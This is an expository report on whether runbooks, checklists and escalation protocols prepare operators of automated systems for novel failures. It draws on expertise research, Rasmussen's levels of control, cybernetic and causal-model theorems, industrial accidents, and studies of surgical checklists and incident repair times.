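# Routine and adaptive expertise in work with automated systems: can runbooks prepare people for novel failures?

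## What are routine and adaptive expertise, and what does the operator of an automated system do?

An automated system is a machine or program that does a task by itself while people supervise it. Examples include an airliner's autopilot and the software that spreads visitors across a website's servers. The supervisors, who may have to step in, are called operators. They include pilots, control-room workers and on-call engineers. Employers usually give them written procedures for the failures that designers foresaw. Sooner or later some operator meets a novel failure, which is a failure or combination of failures that neither the procedures nor the operator's training covered.

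People disagree about what helps operators handle novel failures. Psychologists distinguish routine expertise, the ability to solve familiar kinds of problems quickly and accurately with known methods, from adaptive expertise, the ability to change a method or devise a new one when the known methods do not fit. One view is that procedures produce people who can only follow procedures, and that operators should therefore be taught how the system works. This view combines three claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false: that procedures are insufficient for novel failures, that they make people worse at handling them, and that understanding the system solves the problem.

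### The operator's job

Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides this work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. When something breaks, the operator notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, intervenes, and eventually hands control back to the machine.

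Each step can go wrong independently of the others. An engineer may notice a fault late but still diagnose it correctly, or diagnose it wrongly and then carry out the wrong repair without error. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an operator who finds that the automation is not working properly must either call a more experienced colleague or take over, and that taking over requires both manual skill to steady the process and a separate cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

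Most of the time, operators need neither routine nor adaptive expertise. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Operators get little practice at diagnosis during quiet shifts, and the skills they need to take over from the automation may fade.

### Runbooks, checklists and escalation protocols

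A runbook is a set of written steps for handling a named condition in a system; some workplaces call it a playbook or troubleshooting guide. GitLab's *Alert Playbook Management* sets out the software company's rules for writing these pages. The entry for an alert should contain detailed troubleshooting steps (servers to log in to, commands to run, dashboards to check), possible fixes with links to past incidents, and the other systems whose failure could set off the alert. For example, a database problem can trigger an alert about Sidekiq, a program that works through queued background jobs. An engineer who reads this can check the database early instead of repeatedly restarting Sidekiq. Because it describes how parts of the system depend on each other, a good runbook already contains some of the understanding that people often contrast with runbooks.

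A checklist is a short list of actions or checks, usually completed in order. Before landing, a pilot uses one to confirm that the wheels are down and the flaps set. The pilot already knows how to do both, and the checklist guards against forgetting. Checklists can also organise training. In Google's *On-Call*, two engineers preparing a new team listed about two dozen areas to practise before anyone took a shift, including draining traffic away from a group of servers and rolling back a bad software release. Actions like these work against many different faults.

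An escalation protocol is a rule about when an operator must pass a problem on, and to whom. For example, an operator might have to wake the head of the database team if payments are still failing after fifteen minutes. GitLab wants such a rule in every playbook, and the principles in Google's *Incident Response* include a clear line of command and declaring incidents early and often. An operator can follow a time limit without knowing what is wrong, but the rule assumes that someone further up the line will know more.

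### Hatano and Inagaki's two kinds of expert

The distinction between routine and adaptive experts comes from Hatano and Inagaki, two Japanese psychologists mainly interested in how children learn. In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984), they asked what happens when people practise a procedure repeatedly without being taught why it works.

Hatano and Inagaki argued that some people do not get beyond routine expertise. These routine experts are "outstanding in terms of speed, accuracy, and automaticity of performance" but inflexible when the problem is new. Hatano and Inagaki imagined an amateur gardener who has raised Saint Paulias many times in a greenhouse with automatic control of temperature and humidity. The gardener can grow the flowers by following the prescription, without knowing what the plant needs or what is in the fertiliser, and the skill works only as long as the materials and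 devices stay the same.

An adaptive expert performs procedures efficiently and also understands them. By Hatano and Inagaki's tests, someone understands a skill if they can explain why it works, or at least judge which variations on it would be appropriate, or modify it when the constraints change. Their example is an experienced farmer who can cope with unusual weather or a plant disease. A later encyclopedia article by Hatano, Ericsson and Hoffman lists three abilities of adaptive experts in ascending order: understanding why their procedures work, modifying them when needed, and inventing new ones when no known procedure works.

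The farmer has what Hatano and Inagaki called conceptual knowledge, which the gardener lacks. This is knowledge of the thing the procedure acts on and of its surroundings. It gives each step a meaning and provides grounds for choosing a substitute. Without it, they wrote, a person whose procedure has reached its limits can only try things at random or make small adjustments. They counted mental models as one form of conceptual knowledge. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person runs forward in the mind to explain and predict the system's behaviour.

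Mental models can be crude or false. Hatano and Inagaki repeat an observation of a five-year-old who had been growing flowers and concluded that flowers, like people, collapse if they eat nothing and fall ill if they eat too much. This is wrong as botany, but it correctly predicts that overfeeding harms flowers. Structural understanding is more demanding. It means knowing a system's parts, how they affect one another and why a procedure works. Every operator has some mental model of the system, and whether it amounts to structural understanding depends on how much of it is right.

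The gardener and the farmer may look equally good on familiar tasks, because a procedure that fits the situation produces the right result whether or not the person understands it. In their research review, *How experts deal with novel situations*, Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014) describe both kinds of expert as having the same extent of domain knowledge and performing flawlessly in familiar situations. The difference appears when the task, the method or the desired result is not known in advance. An employer who tests operators only on faults that the runbooks cover therefore cannot tell whether those who pass are routine or adaptive experts.

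Routine expertise carries over to some new tasks, which psychologists call transfer. Hatano and Inagaki reported several cases among abacus users. Third-graders who took abacus lessons after school became faster and more accurate at written sums and made fewer systematic errors, though they did not better understand why one carries or borrows a digit. The best abacus users calculated on an imagined abacus and could repeat fifteen digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit was ordinary. In these cases, skills transferred to tasks that shared components with abacus calculation, and understanding did not contribute. The drilled skills of an automated system's operator would probably transfer in the same way, helping in a novel failure to the extent that it calls for actions the operator has drilled.

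### The conditions that produce adaptive experts

Hatano and Inagaki proposed three factors that influence whether practice leads to routine or adaptive expertise. The first is how much the system people work with varies. Weather and plants differ from year to year, so a farmer has to adjust and sees what the adjustments do. People can't learn this way from a standardised system. The second is how much depends on the result. People experiment, often playfully, when little is at stake, but when they work for a reward they stick to the conventional version because it seems safest. The third is whether the people around them value understanding or promptness. In a group that values promptness, asking why looks like a waste of time.

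They offered these as speculation and said the evidence was scanty. Their most direct support came from their own experiment, in which college students translated a letter from English into Japanese. Students who expected an evaluation spent longer on it and looked up more words, but did less to spell out passages that a reader could understand only by inference. Translating a letter is quite different from running a greenhouse, and even more different from running a reactor.

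Still, working with an automated system gives the operator poor conditions on all three counts. Automation exists largely to remove variation, and Hatano and Inagaki worried that modern technology does nothing to help people acquire conceptual knowledge. The stakes are high, so operators don't experiment on a live reactor. Organisations that count minutes of lost service also have good reason to reward promptness. If the speculation is right, ordinary work with automation will tend to produce routine experts whether or not anyone writes a runbook. That makes it harder to show that runbooks cause inflexibility, because the working conditions that lead a company to write them might be enough to explain it.

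In 1992 Hatano and Inagaki revised the list. Their four conditions are meeting novel problems fairly often, discussing and arguing with others, being free from urgent external demands, and belonging to a group that values understanding. The main change is the addition of argument, which is also the condition an operations team could most easily arrange.

### How later authors defined and measured adaptive expertise

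Most later work starts from Hatano and Inagaki's contrast but defines adaptive expertise in different ways. Ward, Schraagen and colleagues (2019), in *Reflections on the Study of Expertise and Its Implications for Tomorrow's World*, define adaptive skill as timely changes in understanding, plans, goals and methods that let a person achieve the original intention, or a better one under the changed circumstances. This definition suits operators well because it includes a pilot who gives up on the destination and lands safely elsewhere. *Exploring adaptive expertise in residency*, on doctors in training, reports a definition based on ways of knowing: keeping some distance between one's past beliefs and the problem at hand, monitoring one's own understanding, and seeking out chances to learn. A Monash University presentation cites Schwartz, Bransford and Sears's idea that people become adaptive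 experts along a corridor in which efficiency and innovation grow in balance, which would make routine skill part of the route to adaptive expertise.

The measures vary even more than the definitions. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues found 21 suitable studies among 124 articles. Studies commonly trained people on a task and then tested them on a more complex version of it. Others asked supervisors, peers or the participants for ratings, often with an instrument that covers eight kinds of adaptability, including coping with work stress, other cultures and physical hardship. Only some of these kinds have much to do with finding an unlisted fault.

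In *Measuring adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in (becoming) healthcare professionals*, Hissink, Pelgrim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 instruments from healthcare and other fields, 12 of which were self-evaluations. They found no unified definition and very uneven evidence that the instruments are valid. In the instrument closest to operators' work, colleagues watch and comment on videos of people doing their jobs. Its developers tried it with train drivers, ferry drivers and train dispatchers, among others. The reviewers rated the evidence for its validity as moderate and for its reliability as limited. So a railway or a software company has no established test for identifying its adaptive experts. If a dispatcher agrees on a questionnaire that she copes well with change, her employer learns very little about how she would handle a fault that is in no manual.

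### Is it only ordinary expertise on harder problems?

A more basic worry is that adaptive experts may just be more skilled than routine experts, and that the difference shows only when problems are hard enough.

The usual tests make this reading plausible. If the "novel" task is the training task with more information to track and more actions to coordinate, whoever learned the training task best should do best on it. The correlations in the review fit this prediction and can be explained without a second kind of expertise. In a flight simulation, trainees' rated skill correlated at 0.62 with their performance in the more complex session. In two simulation studies, how much people knew correlated with performance in the more complex session at 0.41 and 0.46.

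Some authors reject the distinction between routine and adaptive expertise. Ward, Gore and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Skill as The Conditio Sine Qua Non of Expertise*, argue that all expertise requires adaptive skill, so the term "adaptive expert" is nearly redundant. They also examined 140 publications and found that the literature was largely conceptual, with little data. *Re-examining the integration of routine and adaptive expertise*, a review about precision technical skills in the health professions, goes further and questions whether any skilled movement is routine, because the body never repeats an action exactly. That is probably true of movement, but it doesn't help much in understanding an operator who correctly executes the wrong runbook.

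Two findings in Bohle Carbonell and colleagues' review are harder to explain as a matter of more or less skill. Barnett and Koslowski gave restaurant managers, business consultants and business students an unfamiliar problem in running a restaurant. The consultants did better than the managers, even though restaurants were the managers' own field, and differences in how much the participants reasoned from theory accounted for the advantage. The consultants had worked on a variety of businesses, which is roughly Hatano and Inagaki's first condition. Rayne and colleagues followed students at levels from high school to the third year of university through a course and scored whether they brought several perspectives to a problem not discussed in class. Students with more prior knowledge improved less. The researchers attributed this to years of drill, though students who start ahead may also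 have less room to improve.

The objection seriously weakens the tests but weakens the idea less. A study that matched people on familiar problems and then compared them on unfamiliar ones would answer it, but Bohle Carbonell and colleagues note that the field has few controlled experiments. Until there are more, it seems safer to treat "adaptive" as describing how someone handled a certain kind of problem than as a type of person.

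### Rasmussen's three levels of control

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published a scheme that describes what a person is doing at a given moment, rather than the kind of person they are, as Hatano and Inagaki do. His scheme came out of the kind of workplace this report is about. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians debug electronics.

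At the skill level, people act smoothly without conscious control, as when riding a bicycle. At the rule level, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, someone else's instructions or earlier problem-solving. Following a runbook is behaviour at this level. At the knowledge level, the person has no rule to apply, so they have to state the goal explicitly, think of possible plans and test them, either by trying them out or by working through their effects in a mental model.

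Rasmussen tied each level to a different way of reading the same instrument, such as a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. An operator who is holding the flow at a set point tracks the needle continuously and corrects any deviation, using the reading as a *signal*. If the meter shows flow when the valve is closed, the operator may know a rule for that, which is to recalibrate the meter. The reading is then a *sign* that triggers a stored action. If the meter still shows flow after recalibration, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to treat the reading as a *symbol* and reason about its physical cause, perhaps a leak.

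Moving from sign to symbol is hard. Rasmussen illustrated this with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. One operator, Frederick, took a high level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, to mean too much water because he was interpreting the gauge through the emergency procedure. The reactor was losing water. Another operator, Faust, said the crew searched several procedures for the proper one, which "has not been written, in fact."

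Routine expertise maps usefully but loosely onto the skill and rule levels, and adaptive expertise onto the knowledge level. Beginners also work at the knowledge level, since everything is unfamiliar to them, but they do it badly because they have nothing to reason with. Experts spend most of their time at the lower levels, and Rasmussen saw operating from signs as a normal way to be efficient. Adaptive experts stand out because they can notice when a rule no longer fits and have a mental model good enough to build a new rule.

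Even then, working at the knowledge level is difficult. People can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they follow a single chain of causes even when many causes interact, and Rasmussen observed that they seldom backtrack or develop an alternative. One remedy is to change the level of description. In his account, an operator can represent a plant as physical parts, as functions such as heat transfer, or as a whole with a purpose. The plant's purpose explains why its functions and parts should work as they do, while the physical parts explain what caused a fault. Structural understanding includes both kinds of explanation. An operator who knows only the parts may find the broken valve and still not know which of the plant's functions have to be kept going without it.

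### Four grades of novelty

It is unclear how new a failure must be before routine or adaptive expertise is no longer enough. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues found that no article they reviewed described how large a change must be to require adaptive expertise, or when it becomes too large for anyone to handle. This makes results hard to compare, because one researcher can call a problem novel when another would call it a variation on the training task.

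A hypothetical online shop stores its orders in a database and keeps a standby copy. In the runbook for a full disk, the operator deletes old log files, restarts the database, and switches to the standby if that fails. In the runbook for a standby that has fallen out of date, the operator rebuilds it from the main database.

| Grade of novelty | What happens in the shop | What is left of the runbook |
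|---|---|---|
| Known fault in an unfamiliar setting | The disk fills during the biggest sale of the year, when a restart would lose hundreds of orders. | The steps still cure the fault, but the operator has to weigh their side effects. |
| Unlisted fault of a known kind | The disk has plenty of space but has reached its limit on the number of files, so the database cannot create new ones. | Deleting a few large logs does not help. The idea behind the step, freeing whatever has run out, still does. |
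| Unforeseen combination | The disk is full, the restart fails, and the standby is hours out of date. | Each runbook relies on the part that the other is meant to repair. |
| Failure that breaks the designers' assumptions | The disk returns a "saved" message for orders that it has lost, and every dashboard looks normal. | Nothing triggers a runbook, and the instruments for choosing one are unreliable. |

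Faust's search among several procedures at Three Mile Island resembles the case of the unforeseen combination. Frederick's testimony suggests the case of the broken assumption, because he told Congress that the indications suited the accidents designers had anticipated and could lead to wrong inferences in others.

Structural understanding clearly helps in the three milder grades. Someone who knows why the full-disk runbook works can see when using it has serious drawbacks, what to substitute for a step, and why two runbooks conflict. It is less clear whether this understanding helps when an assumption has failed. Operators learn how a system works largely from its designers and their documents, so an operator's mental model may well include the failed assumption, and confidence in that model could then hinder the operator.

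The grades depend on the person as well as the fault. An engineer who saw a system run out of files at a previous job will recognise the problem at once. The grades also don't measure difficulty, since a listed fault that takes forty delicate steps to fix may be harder to handle than an unlisted one with an easy remedy.

Novel failures can change which operators perform best. In a study reviewed by Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, Neal and colleagues taught one group of fire management trainees, but not a control group, to recognise exceptions to the standard rules. The group taught exceptions did better on test cases that shared features with the training, but the control group did better on cases with no familiar features.

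## Why do written procedures run out?

A written procedure relies on assumptions about the system, and in a novel failure at least one of them is false. Depending on which one is false, most of the runbook may still be usable, or nobody may open it.

### The parts of a procedure

Barshi, Mauro and colleagues (2016) write in *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a NASA guide for airlines, that every procedure should specify what it is for, when to use it, who does each step, how to do it, and how to confirm that it worked. "When" includes both the trigger, which prompts the operator to start the procedure, and the assumed state, which the system has to be in for the steps to work. A procedure also needs an exit, the point at which the operator stops following it. In a cloud-computing guide described in *StepFly* (2025), for example, the engineer checks whether the availability of two services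 rises and falls together and, if it does, hands the incident to the team that runs the upstream service.

A hypothetical 1,000-litre tank, with liquid flowing in and out, might have this runbook for a high level:

| Part | What the runbook contains | A case the author did not foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The gauge reads more than 900 litres. | The gauge sticks at 860, so no alarm sounds. |
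| Assumed state | The inlet valve works and the drain is clear. | Sludge has blocked the drain. |
| Steps | Close the inlet, then open the drain fully. | Closing the inlet overheats a pump further up the line. |
| Expected result | The level falls below 800 litres within ten minutes. | The level falls because the tank has split. |
| Exit | Reopen the inlet, or call the supervisor if the level has not fallen. | The supervisor is busy with the same fault on four other tanks. |

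The cue to start a procedure matters most for rare faults. Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams* that people perform frequent tasks reliably but depend on cues, such as a light or a colleague's call, for rare ones. Most emergency procedures cover rare tasks, so even a perfect set of steps won't help if no cue prompts operators to start them.

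Barshi and colleagues illustrate the assumed state with an airliner's hydraulic pump. The brakes and steering may need hydraulic pressure, so a procedure might tell the crew to switch the pump on before taxiing. But pressure takes time to build, and the pump may not be running even with its switch on. They propose an extra step in which the crew confirms the pressure on a display. This works only for assumptions that the procedure's writer has noticed.

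A procedure can be correct and still take too long. Bashatah and colleagues give the example of Swissair 111, which crashed into the sea sixteen minutes after its crew reported smoke. They list Ethiopian Airlines 302 as a case where the procedure lacked a step for disconnecting the automatic throttle. Both accidents had several causes, so these labels are only illustrations. The paper suggests Air France 447, with a question mark, as an accident for which no procedure existed. It can be hard to tell whether a procedure was missing or the crew didn't recognise that it applied.

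Many gaps in runbooks are unrelated to novelty. *FixItFlow* (2026), a paper on generating troubleshooting guides automatically, cites an internal study in which missing information made up 32% of the problems with existing guides, broken links 13% and incorrect instructions 11%. Careful maintenance would fix much of this. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI model to compare operators' actions in past incidents with the runbooks and list the gaps. Such a review helps operators when the same failure happens again, but not when it first occurs.

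### Counting the combinations

Suppose a system has 20 components, each of which either works or has failed. There are 20 possible single failures, 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. In total, there are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations of failures. This count leaves out partial failures and the order in which components fail, both of which can change the right response.

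Runbook authors can't safely ignore these combinations, even though most will never occur. Suppose each component fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. Any particular pair then fails on the same day about once in 2,700 years, so a runbook for it would almost certainly go unused. But at least two components will fail on the same day about once every 15 years. A company with 15 such systems should expect a double failure about once a year, usually in a pair that nobody there has seen fail together before. Real components often share a power supply or a software update, which makes joint failures more common than in this example.

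The count overstates how many procedures a team would need. If two failures don't interact, the operator can follow one runbook and then the other. A pair needs its own runbook only when one failure interferes with the repair of the other, as in the online shop whose standby database was out of date when the main one would not restart. If one pair in ten is like this, a team could write the 19 extra runbooks, but it would first have to identify those pairs. That takes structural understanding, so the author of the runbooks needs it even if the operator does not.

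Barshi and colleagues also warn against longer manuals, because pilots struggle to learn and remember too many mandatory procedures. For situations nobody anticipated, they recommend that an airline set general policies and, behind those, a clear order of priorities. A crew that knows safety comes before punctuality can break off a landing without finding a page that describes their exact situation.

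### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The number of combinations would matter less if a few responses could handle all of them. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out when this is possible in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), using a game played on a table. Player D, who stands for disturbances, picks a row. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they cross is the outcome. For an operator, the rows are failures and the columns are the available responses.

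Ashby excluded tables that make the game too easy for R by assuming that no single response brings two disturbances to the same outcome. Each outcome can then appear only once in a column. In a table with nine rows and three columns, R can therefore get the same outcome in at most three rows, so at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes remain however well R plays. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which is the law of requisite variety.

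The law implies that a team with ten responses would be left with at least 19 different outcomes across the 190 double failures. If only one outcome is acceptable, the team could secure it for at most ten of those failures.

Ashby remarked that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table. Real systems often don't meet the law's condition, so each one needs checking. For example, restarting a program clears many different faults with the same result, a working program. Ashby allowed for such cases. If each response can bring k disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum falls to D/(kR).

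Shutdown is the extreme case. If cutting off power and supplies leaves a plant stopped and harmless whatever has failed, shutdown brings every disturbance to the same outcome. Ashby's condition then fails completely, so the one response can work for all 190 pairs and for failures that nobody has listed. But the plant stops doing its job, and some systems, such as an airliner in flight, have no comparable safe state they can reach immediately.

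Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, rejects a version of the law that people often quote without the condition, in which a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

Operators need to be able to tell failures apart, as well as have enough responses to them. In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance before choosing a response, but an operator sees only what the instruments show. If two failures look identical on the instruments, the operator will respond to both in the same way, even if the manual contains the right response to each.

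### A tank with a stuck gauge

Suppose the gauge on the tank described above sticks at 860 litres. Ten litres a minute flow in and eight flow out, so the contents grow by two litres a minute. After 30 minutes the gauge still shows 860, but the tank holds 920. The true level passed the 900-litre trigger ten minutes earlier. The steps in the runbook would have worked, but nobody had a reason to look at them. The tank will overflow 70 minutes after the gauge stuck.

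An operator who understands the tank can calculate that 60 litres are missing from the reading (30 × (10 − 8) = 60). Because the operator knows that the level should be rising, a flat gauge is alarming, though it would reassure someone watching for a high level. In Rasmussen's terms, the operator has stopped treating the reading as a sign and started reasoning about its cause.

The sum doesn't identify the fault. The gauge may have stuck, a flowmeter may be wrong, or the tank may be leaking two litres a minute, in which case the gauge is right. The operator has to find out some other way, perhaps with a dipstick. Closing the inlet in the meantime prevents an overflow in all three cases.

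Once somebody has thought of the calculation, the runbook can include a step to compare the change on the gauge with the inflow minus the outflow every ten minutes. A simple alarm could make the same comparison. So in this example somebody has to understand the tank, but it could be the runbook's author instead of the operator on shift.

A much larger tank failed in a similar way at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005. According to *Buncefield*, the official report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Tank 912 had a gauge for employees to watch and an independent switch to stop filling if the level got too high. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) reports investigators' findings that petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, the gauge reading stopped changing at around 3 a.m., and the tank should have been full by 5.20.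 At that rate, the reading was nearly 1,300 cubic metres too low by then. The switch also failed, and the overflow led to a huge explosion and fire.

*Buncefield why did it happen* (Brazier, 2011) repeats the official summary's conclusion that there was no means to alert the control room with both devices out of action. Staff could have noticed the problem through a calculation if they had a reliable figure for the flow, but their equipment did not make such checks easy. According to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005*, supervisors relied heavily on the gauging system and had one screen for all the tanks. They could fully view only one tank at a time, often with other tanks' windows stacked behind it.

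### Does good control require a model?

The operator who did the sum used a mental model of the tank. Several researchers have tried to prove that any successful controller must have a model of what it controls. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their set-up, a system enters various states with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

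If a regulator responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting towards the response whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never produces two different outcomes from one state, and the simplest optimal regulator has a single fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to responses as a model of the system.

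That is a very weak sense of "model". An index that assigns one runbook page to each alert would qualify, and so would a regulator that shuts the plant down whatever happens, if shutdown always leads to the same outcome. A regulator that makes the tank overflow every night is optimal, because the measure is predictability.

Later authors have made related complaints. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes criticism that the theorem's definitions are loose and its proof does not clearly establish the main claim. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that are no more complicated than necessary, a limit Conant and Ashby acknowledged.

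Virgo and colleagues then prove a version that applies to every good regulator. Whenever a device keeps a system within an acceptable set of states, an observer can consistently interpret the device as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial. Even a doorstop has a model by this standard, because an observer can interpret it as always believing that all is well. Employers want operators whose beliefs change with new evidence, and the theorem can't show that good performance requires this.

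### Richens and Everitt's theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. Their agent can be a person, a firm or a program. It observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Then something changes one or more variables in the environment, for example by fixing one at a new value. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise before deciding again. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one.

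Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally after all such changes, including random mixtures of them, an observer can work out the true causal model from its decisions. This model covers every variable that affects the payoff and shows which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. If the agent's expected payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, the observer recovers an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions.

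The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an operator must decide whether to send a technician to a valve. Sending one is right if the valve has jammed and wrong if it hasn't, and the two mistakes are equally bad, so the operator should send the technician when the chance of a jam is above one half. Now suppose someone deliberately jams the valve with probability q and tells the operator what q is. If the operator starts sending the technician at q = 0.375, the total chance of a jam at that point must be one half. If p is the chance that the valve jams by itself, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. An observer can therefore work out p from the operator's decisions without being told it. Richens and Everitt show that enough tests of this kind reveal the whole network of causes.

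This is a better argument for structural understanding than the good regulator theorem, partly because it implies that a complete list of the best responses to every change would contain the same information as a causal model, but in a far less compact form. If each of 20 components depends directly on at most two others, 80 probabilities are enough to describe the system, even though it has more than a million possible combinations of failures.

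The assumptions are demanding, however. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including very unlikely ones. The best decision also has to depend on the state of the environment, which excludes systems where shutdown is always the right answer. The assumption that the agent knows what has changed is less of a problem. Operators usually have to find this out themselves, but an agent that has to find out needs at least as much knowledge as one that is told.

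Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect the environment on which the payoff depends. This fits one of their examples, in which a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a new treatment and has to sort them by risk. But an operator who opens a valve changes that environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

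Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue multi-stage goals. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer, which is similar to the choice an escalation protocol governs. A competent robot's choice reveals which option is more likely to succeed, and from enough choices an observer can estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The result assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is not true in a plant where an explosion can't be undone. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never acts at random, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both of these assumptions.

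Richens and colleagues also found that agents don't need such a model if they aim only at the immediate result of their next action, and that an imperfect agent can perform well while being badly wrong about rare events. Since novel failures are rare, years of good performance are weak evidence that an operator understands them.

### Why the theorems do not show that operators need taught theory

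The theorems are about the information in an agent's decisions, not how the agent got it. Richens and Everitt's result holds however the agent learned, and Conant and Ashby allowed that a model might have been "simply developed as the regulator was improved". An operator might build a causal model by practising on many different faults, and might never be able to put it into words. An operator can also take a course on how the plant works and still end up with a wrong model.

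Richens and Everitt's conclusion also applies only to agents that are robust to a very wide range of changes, and perhaps no human operator is. An employer may be satisfied with someone who handles the few dozen faults that actually occur and shuts the system down otherwise. That person might need only a small part of the causal model.

The mathematics also leaves out the effort of using a model. An operator with an accurate causal model of the tank could in principle work out a good decision, but working at Rasmussen's knowledge level is hard, and the operator may not reach the answer within 70 minutes. Only experiments with trainees can settle whether lessons in theory help in practice.

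## What do runbooks and checklists improve, and what do they cost?

Most failures that operators meet are familiar, so a procedure that helps with those may be worth having even if it does nothing for novel ones. The best evidence that procedures help comes from hospitals. Surgical teams don't supervise an automated system, but much like operators in a crisis, they face an event that is rare for any one person and have to recall steps that someone else worked out long ago.

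### Trials of crisis checklists

In Arriaga and colleagues' *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), teams from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals handled emergencies in a simulated operating room. Becker's ASC, a trade publication, reports that the trial had 17 teams and 106 scenarios. Each team had checklists for a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the other half. Teams missed 23% of the steps from memory and 6% with the checklists. Because every team worked both ways, differences in skill between teams can't explain the gap.

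The measure somewhat favours the checklists, because the researchers counted how many recommended steps the teams carried out, and a team that reads the steps aloud and follows them will score well. A simulation can't show whether those steps save patients. The crises were all known conditions with established treatments. NEJM Clinician's list of them includes a severe allergic reaction, an air bubble in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest. The trial therefore doesn't show how a checklist affects a team whose patient has a condition that no checklist describes.

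Later trials had mixed results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a study in emergency departments, summarises two more simulations. On a simulated surgical ward, a written aid cut the share of omitted critical steps from 33% to 10%. In a simulated intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key items performed from 7 to 9. But *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports no significant effect when primary-care staff handled simulated emergencies in their own workplaces. It notes that the earlier studies used volunteers in simulated environments, who may not behave like staff at work.

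Another possible explanation is that staff in the primary-care trial lacked some of the skills they needed. They used the adrenaline injector incorrectly in 76% of instances, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask. A checklist that reminds a nurse to give adrenaline won't teach her to use the injector. Checklists probably help most when people can already do every step but might forget one under stress.

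### How much faster do runbooks make repairs?

The best-known figure in computing comes from Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016). Its opening chapter, *Introduction*, credits playbooks with "roughly a 3x improvement" in mean time to repair, compared with "winging it". The chapter gives no data and cites no study to support this figure. It also doesn't separate the effect of the playbook from that of practice, because the engineer it goes on to praise has both.

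Ten years later, *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) still cites the number as an example of the measurable value of knowledge from past incidents. The number is actually a judgement by the Google vice-president who founded the company's reliability team. It is some evidence, though nobody outside Google can check it. The passage that gives the number also warns that no playbook replaces engineers who can think on the fly.

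In *How to Mitigate the Incident?*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2020) examined two years of incidents in 18 of Microsoft's online services. Engineers had recorded using a troubleshooting guide for 27.2% of incidents, ranging from 1.3% in one service to 85.2% in another. The true share is probably higher, since some engineers use a guide without recording it. Low coverage wasn't always due to neglect, because some services run in the background and hardly affect users when they fail, and some incidents clear up before anyone needs to act.

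Jiang and colleagues then compared mitigation times for incidents with and without guides in the 11 services where at least a tenth of incidents had one. Mitigation time is the time until the service works again, even if the underlying cause hasn't been fixed. Averaged across the services, incidents without a guide took six times as long, but one service had a ratio of 20.3. Without that service, the average is about 4.7, and in four of the 11 services the ratio was 1.4 or lower. In one of those four, incidents with guides took longer. The researchers sampled that service's incidents without guides and found that about 87% had ended by themselves.

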